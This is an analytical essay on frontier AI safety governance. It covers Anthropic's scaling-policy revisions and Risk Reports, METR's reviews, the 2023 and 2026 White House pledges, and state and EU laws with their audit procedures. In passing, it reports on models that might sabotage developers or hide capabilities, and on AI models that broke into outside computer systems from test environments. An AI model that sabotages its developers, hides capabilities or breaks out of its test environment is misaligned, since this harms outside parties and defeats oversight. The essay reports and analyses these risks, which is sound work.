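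The older versions also excused Anthropic in that case, but in a different way. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore started from a high level of protection and needed a reason to lower it, whereas it now starts from a lower level and raises it only if it has a clear lead or the others do the same. The difference matters most when nobody can establish what rivals are doing, because the old rule would then have required Anthropic to stay at the higher level, while the new one allows it to stay at the lower level.

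The promise would still bind Anthropic if every leading competitor opened itself to outside checks and passed. Anthropic would then have to match them or delay, and everyone would know that. This is close to the declaration of willingness that Björnsson asks of group members. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expects these clauses to do little good or harm. He sees them as a signal of intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He also thinks a stricter promise, such as one to pause unless Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are careful, could commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea.

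OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote clauses about competitors in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April, resembles Anthropic's old approach. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. In the February version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no standard of evidence for deciding whether they had. OpenAI is easier to hold to its clause, because using it without an announcement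 would plainly be a breach.

### Risk Reports and arguments from marginal risk

The new policy makes up for some of what it dropped by requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it is going ahead. The reports cover all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including at least those that do large-scale research inside the company without human direction. Williams and Freund consider this disclosure about internal models a real improvement. They wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

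The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the format. Its section on models that might act against their developers' wishes presents its case in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then lists the weak points of the case and includes a review in which Anthropic's own model, Claude, evaluates the assessment.

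A Risk Report may conclude that the danger is high and that Anthropic should continue anyway. The most likely justification is that Anthropic's marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the risk other developers' systems already pose. But every developer can make this argument. Suppose each of six developers runs a risk of 2%, again independently. The combined risk is 11.4%, nearly four times the 3% limit. Without any one of them it would be 9.6%, so all six can truthfully say in the same year that they each add only 1.8 percentage points to a risk that would be far too high in any case. A developer's added risk also shrinks as the others' combined risk grows. If the others' combined risk were 50%, the same developer would add just one percentage point.

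Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a marginal risk analysis as one that keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The six developers together can avoid these risks, though a single developer may be unable to.

Anthropic has put some obstacles in the way of using the argument carelessly. Its reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must also publish:

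- what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards;
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it sees in going ahead;
- what it has done to warn the public and to press for regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the report, the board must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with oversight powers at the company. These rules make the argument more embarrassing to use, which may have some value, but they do not limit how much risk it can justify.

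### Who checks

Anthropic mostly decides for itself when a Risk Report must have a full outside review. Its policy requires one only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the second condition holds. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

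Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time and to approve or reject the reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust did not request a review for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if he were a trustee, he would at minimum request one next time.

Anthropic has nevertheless invited reviews before it had to, mainly from METR, with mixed results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and found the evidence generally clear.

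In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence Anthropic gave, but agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since.

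Without this review, the public would have had no easy way to notice that the report's correct conclusion was inadequately supported. The next report did somewhat better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the report described.

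METR also published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Competition makes outside checks necessary, but it also gives a company a decent reason to censor them. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

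Anthropic also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people, but does not judge whether the report was correct. In 2024, an internal review found the kind of lapse such a check might catch, a round of tests completed three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

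That episode also indicates that the policy requires few consequences for a breach. Staff can report a suspected violation anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate and protect them from retaliation. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board, and it "may" tell the public. The policy itself provides for no fine and gives competitors and customers no right to compensation. Anthropic can also change the policy with the board's approval, and the new version can take effect the day it is published. The company can therefore lawfully rewrite a rule before it becomes awkward to follow. Because Anthropic has to publish a record of what changed, the main penalty for doing so is embarrassment.

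### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic updated the policy four times between April and July 2026 and still listed the July version, 3.4, as current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes, such as the Trust's new powers, strengthened oversight. Version 3.4 also reduced the minimum audience for complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees. The threshold changes probably matter more, since most of the other rules depend on the thresholds.

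In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically. The second condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress, and it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible and that progress will accelerate further.

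Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, which together count as a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 also addressed the case where AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up and the overall rate stays level. Anthropic decided that this does not count as crossing the threshold, because a level trend gives less reason to expect an acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

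In May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" capable groups make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the August report, as The Next Web noted, Anthropic said that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic therefore appears to have raised the threshold just as its models reached it. However, the May revision also made one part of the definition stricter by including weapons with consequences comparable to those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas the old threshold covered only far more destructive weapons.

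In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment. Because misleading investors in a prospectus is illegal, the statement carries more weight than a blog post would. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document stating that the model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

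Both statements can be true, but they leave unclear which of the policy's commitments apply now. The policy requires outside review of reports that cover a highly capable model, and on a literal reading Anthropic may not have one yet. The commitment for when Anthropic is in the lead has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic has such a model or will "imminently" develop one, which may well be true. The second is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy does not require Anthropic to tell anyone whether it has that evidence.

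### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky defends the rewrite partly because it makes honesty easier inside the company. Under the old policy, if staff had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down alone. That would have done the company great harm and, he thinks, brought the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed, though he does not believe that anyone made an unreasonable call. A Risk Report does not automatically trigger a pause or slowdown, so its writers can be franker. He also thinks that people work harder towards an ambitious but achievable goal than towards one that looks hopeless. And because he doubts that any frontier company would really stop for long on its own, he sees little harm in admitting this.

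Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's policy but came to view it mildly favourably. Anthropic could have honoured its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause when the time came, with every incentive to argue that the added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option to a commitment that nobody would follow in practice.

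Williams and Freund still have serious reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. Williams and Freund also suggest easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for every release above a certain level of capability. Requiring board approval is hard to argue against, since it would take little effort and outsiders could check it.

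Mowshowitz makes a simpler objection. Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so if it does less itself, its safeguards are, by its own account, not enough.

Anthropic can correctly answer that the recommendations are for the whole industry, and that the industry would not be safe if Anthropic alone followed them. But this does not quite meet the objection, because in the six-developer case each company's care is necessary, but not sufficient. If a hostile state could steal one developer's model, that danger exists whatever the other developers do. The better answer is that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic lowers other companies' risks through its research and example, and that this outweighs the risk it adds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, makes this case. Amodei reports that when new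 recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. The effect may well be real, but outsiders have no good way to measure it and weigh it against the added risk.

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, so it apparently did not wait for any condition in Appendix A to hold. That supports the view that Anthropic can be trusted to do more than it has promised. But the pause was only six weeks, and Karnofsky's doubts were about long pauses. Amodei may extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with the company's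 progress (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An extension would be stronger evidence, especially if competitors released new models in the meantime.

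## Two White House pledges, in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic can rewrite its own policy as soon as its board agrees. But when several companies sign the same text in front of a government, none of them can change it alone, and each knows what the others have promised. Leading AI companies have done this twice at the White House, in 2023 under President Biden and in 2026 under President Trump. Both pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty, so their effect depends largely on whether anyone can tell which companies have kept them.

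### Eight commitments in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments ranged from red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangers) to supporting work on problems like climate change and cancer. The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises.

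The July text covered only models more powerful than the best ones then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read literally, it required nothing of a company whose models were less powerful than these. In September the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the same company's previous best. The pledge then applied to every signatory, but a small developer had to take the full set of precautions even for a model weaker than GPT-4, while GPT-4 itself was still not covered.

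Every signatory made essentially the same commitments, although their businesses were very different. Some largely did not develop models but still promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. In Schulz's terms, the White House applied an equal distributive scheme without asking whether the members were alike enough for it.

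### How the signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept their commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. For example, it draws four indicators from the companies' promise to "generally" empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children.

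The researchers then collected what each of the 16 companies had published about its own practices up to December 31, 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it met, and no point if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

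| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on what models can do and how safe they are | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
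| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored lowest on security of model weights by either of the two averages that Wang and colleagues give, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points in one place and gives it full marks in another.

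The best result, for watermarking, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, partly because many of them already followed a common industry standard for labelling content. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

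### Disclosure and conduct

A company loses a point if it breaks a promise or if it keeps the promise but publishes nothing about it. A company that keeps 80% of its promises and documents two thirds of those would score about 53%, the same as a company that keeps 53% and documents them all.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is fair to judge companies on public evidence when the pledge was so public, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. That is a good argument for holding companies to account, but the score could greatly underestimate what they actually do, especially on security, where describing defences in detail may help a thief.

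Secrecy explains low scores better on some topics than on others. A company wouldn't hide a reward for reporting flaws, because a secret reward attracts no reports. The eight of 16 companies that score zero on this commitment therefore most likely had no such reward for their AI systems. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models.

The scores can also be too high. Because the commitments were vague, the researchers gave points for any step that met a minimum standard, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company with a handful of safety researchers would get the same point for advancing safety research as one with hundreds.

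The vagueness also made scoring hard. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 75.6%. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Because careful researchers working from the same documents differed on nearly a quarter of their judgements, such scores are a weak basis for accusing anyone of a breach.

Companies' own accounts of their compliance were not much help. Salesforce counted its rewards programme for finding software flaws as compliance, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted publicly releasing information about its models as sharing information with others, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, so outsiders can at least see the specific claims they might dispute.

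Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had all signed in July and took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, so signing early does not seem to have mattered much by itself. But that is only one company, and the Forum's members are also mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents.

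Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what evidence would show they had been kept, tailor commitments to each kind of company, and require regular public reports. For instance, every signatory could publish an account of what it had done six months after signing. Publication would not prove that the account was true, but a company that published nothing would be breaking its pledge.

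### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to this standard on one point. Nine of the companies had also signed at the White House. The other seven, which included xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China, made the group much more international. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

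Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a certain date. Williams and Freund's count implies that twelve companies, including Anthropic, had safety frameworks by early 2026. At least four of the 16 Seoul signatories had therefore published none a year after the deadline, or more if some of the twelve never signed in Seoul. This is about as clear as a breach of a voluntary pledge can be, but the pledge had no penalty.

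The promise was easy to check because it required companies to publish a document, but a weak framework fulfils it as well as a strong one. A company can also publish a framework on time and later replace the framework's central promise, as Anthropic did.

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The second White House pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for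 Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledge, and those five averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' scoring.

Six companies signed together, but each took on its obligations separately. In the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commit to four layers of controls and audits, each of which a company could set up without involving another AI developer.

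| Layer | What each company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure its models do not hack other systems in unintended ways | Which tests to use, how much danger is too much, and what to do when a model exceeds that level |
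| Internal team | Empower a team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size, its budget, and whether it can stop a release |
| External assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, what to let them see, how often they report, and whether the public sees the result |
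| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that someone fixes any problems | How independent its members are, how often they meet, and what they do if managers ignore them |

The most important words are probably "operating as intended", which describe what both the internal team and the outside assessor have to check. Each company decides what it intends. Suppose one company designs a filter to block 90% of dangerous requests and another designs one to block 99.9%. If both filters perform as designed, both companies pass, although the first filter lets through a hundred times as many dangerous requests.

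The same gap exists for the group as a whole. If all six companies deliberately accepted a 2% yearly risk of a serious accident, each auditor could truthfully report that the controls were working, even though the total would be far over the 3% limit in the earlier example. No auditor would be responsible for adding up the six risks, and the accord sets no limit on the total.

So far, the companies have only one obligation to each other. Mascellino reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If the meetings produced common standards, "as intended" could come to mean the same thing for all six companies. If the companies also considered themselves bound by the results, they would have, in Collins's terms, the beginnings of a procedure for deciding as a group.

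The accord goes further than the 2023 pledge in some ways. The earlier promise of outside red-teaming applied to major public releases, whereas the new controls also apply during training. That matters because several of the incidents happened before release. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments that turned out to be connected to the internet, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported testing incidents.

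The 2026 accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 pledge. In 2023 the companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, the commitment that outsiders could check most easily. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish anything, and the reports go to the board. If Wang and colleagues repeated their scoring for the new accord, a company that complied fully could still score close to zero.

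It also repeats the uniform treatment they criticised. Nvidia takes on the same four layers as OpenAI, although most of its effect on AI risk probably comes from the chips it sells to other developers, which the layers do not cover.

### Deadlines for the end of the year

At first the accord had no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing by November was not in breach. Trump soon created a task force that could press for them. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it is led by the director of national intelligence and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published deadlines on December 3, after the task force met with the companies. The White House statement names SpaceX, which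 owns xAI, instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has a team, but not whether managers listen to it |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap exists and what it contains |
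| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Very little, and a company that misses an aim has not broken a promise |

Buchanan recommends making imperfect duties definite, and these dates do that for part of the accord. A company without an auditor in October could say it would hire one eventually, but if it still has none in January, it will have broken a definite promise. Journalists will have only six companies to ask. The roadmap is the easiest item to check because a company has to announce it publicly.

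But the companies didn't agree on a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire a reputable firm on December 31, give it limited access, and wait years for a report without missing a deadline. Companies now have a definite duty to hire an auditor, but still only an imperfect duty to undergo the audit that protects the public.

The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the auditor may arrive a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could use that time to help make the standards stricter, but if it helped write them, it would later be judging its own work. If the board committee meets by the end of January, it will probably review compliance without a finished outside assessment. METR's latest review of Anthropic's risk report appeared sixteen weeks after the date the report described, even though METR already knew the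 company well.

A more useful next deadline would be a date for the first completed assessments, with a public summary of what the auditor examined and what the company withheld. The companies could agree to this without settling what counts as safe enough. Outsiders could then compare all six companies' summaries, and a company whose summary was much vaguer than the others' would have to explain why.

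### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so unlike Meta, they have not agreed to hire an auditor by December 31. Their absence does not necessarily mean that they are careless, since both signed in 2023 and in Seoul, and both scored well above the average in Wang and colleagues' study.

No developer based outside the United States signed either pledge, although several had signed one in Seoul. Zhipu, and perhaps Mistral, would be unlikely to sign a pledge to the American president. The absence of foreign developers limits what the accord can achieve even if every signatory keeps it, because a careless company is as dangerous to the public if it never made a promise as if it broke one. Signatories can also cite the companies that did not sign as a reason they cannot slow down.

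### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for someone to come in and examine such complex models. As a reason to let companies police themselves, this fits poorly with the accord's third layer, which requires each company to have an outsider assess its controls.

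Trump was asked, in effect, who would act if things went wrong, and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission may matter because the commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. This power is the closest thing to a legal penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge in the United States. It works better when the promise is precise, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would be more exposed than one whose controls were weak.

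Supporters disagree about how much the accord achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei added that how to deal with AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

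Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, is much more critical. He told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers, because the companies make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences.

Pascal and Huang disagree about whether a company can gain from being less careful than it should be. Huang said after the White House meeting that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and that developers are "moving together as one". If that were true, the companies would have no collective action problem, because each would want to be careful for its own sake. The accord would only need to help them notice their mistakes. If Pascal is right, a company can gain from carelessness, and four layers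 of controls do not change what it gains.

Both descriptions probably fit some decisions. No company wants its model to break out of a test and hack a stranger's computers, so better monitoring could prevent many such accidents without the threat of punishment. "The only way" therefore seems too strong. But some precautions take time, and then the company's interests can conflict with the public's. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to company emails, the executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

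The fourth layer might have helped in that case. The staff had already noticed the danger, and another internal team would have added little if managers could ignore it too. A board committee that heard directly from the staff could have asked the executives to justify the hurry. Yet directors also answer to shareholders who want the company to stay ahead, and the accord gives a director who insists on a delay no assurance that competitors' boards will do the same.

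The signatories committed to these measures whether or not they become law, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord, so for now the companies' own boards are the highest authority it involves.

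## State and EU laws, and what an outside audit can check

Three American states and the European Union now have laws that make parts of the developers' shared aim a legal duty for each company. Unlike the 2026 accord, California law carries a penalty, which the state's attorney general can seek in court if a large developer ignores the safety framework on its website. Illinois, one of the three states, will also require a yearly outside audit.

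### Four sets of rules

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York followed with its State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois came third with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. New York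 and Illinois took most of their definitions from California, so their laws usually share any gaps in California's.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American one. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how a developer can comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, while Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes EU guidelines under which such a company must explain how its own measures ensure compliance and may face more requests for information. The table draws on the three state laws and METR's comparison of all four sets of rules, except for the EU fine, which comes from the AI Act.

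| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, with some exceptions |
| Main documents | Public safety framework; public report with each new model; confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a public audit report | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
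| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency management agency, attorney general and a yearly outside auditor | AI Office; outside evaluators for most new frontier models |
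| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | In force since August 2025; the AI Office has had power to enforce since August 2026 |

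The state laws mostly let each company set its own share of the obligation. A large developer must write and follow a framework that covers ten topics, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model weights. This turns an imperfect duty to be careful into a set of definite duties, somewhat as Buchanan proposed, except that each company writes its own.

Outsiders can check some of these duties without special access because, as with the Seoul commitments, anyone can see whether a document has been published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. The group thinks this may have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

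The state fines are small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue, and for the leading developers it is much less. One fine would do little to deter a company that could gain weeks on its rivals by skipping a step, though the lawsuit might. The EU's maximum fine is at least eleven days' revenue for a company of any size.

### An audit from start to finish

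From 2028, every large developer with duties in Illinois must hire an auditor each year. The law prescribes some parts of the audit in detail and leaves others to the auditor. To see how an audit might go, suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to have a safety committee approve the results in writing before staff use the model widely. The company built 12 models last year.

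1. The auditor sets the standard by turning the framework into questions with definite answers. For each model, did the committee approve the results before wide use began? The auditor should settle what "widely" means before seeing the records, or the company can pick a convenient meaning later. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but these grew up around financial accounts, and auditors will have to adapt them.
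2. The company gives access to everything "reasonably necessary", including complete versions of documents that it published with redactions. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of log entries.
3. The auditor examines records. With 12 models, it can check them all, and for thousands of smaller decisions it would take a random sample. The law does not mention sampling. It matters where the auditor starts, because the committee's file of approvals will not contain a model that never went to the committee. A better start is the computing logs, which should list every model that staff used.
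4. The auditor interviews staff. This is not in the law either, but the auditor must assess whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework, which is hard to do from documents. If the committee approved a model within an hour of getting 200 pages of results, the auditor could ask each member separately what they had read.
5. The auditor writes up its findings. It reports whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. If the committee approved 11 models in time and the twelfth two days late, the auditor has to decide whether the delay was material. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, so readers can find out whether it held any interviews.
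6. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and describes the reasons for the redactions as far as it safely can. The state receives the redacted copy too, and the law doesn't clearly entitle it to a complete one.

The law sets no deadline for completing the audit. It also limits the audit to the section on frameworks and reports. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in another section, so the auditor need not check whether the company met it unless the company's framework promises to meet it.

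### Correct procedure and low risk

Even if all 12 approvals were on time, the committee may have approved a model it thought had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. As under the 2026 accord, the auditor could still truthfully give the company a good report. METR describes the Illinois audit as procedural, because the law never directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

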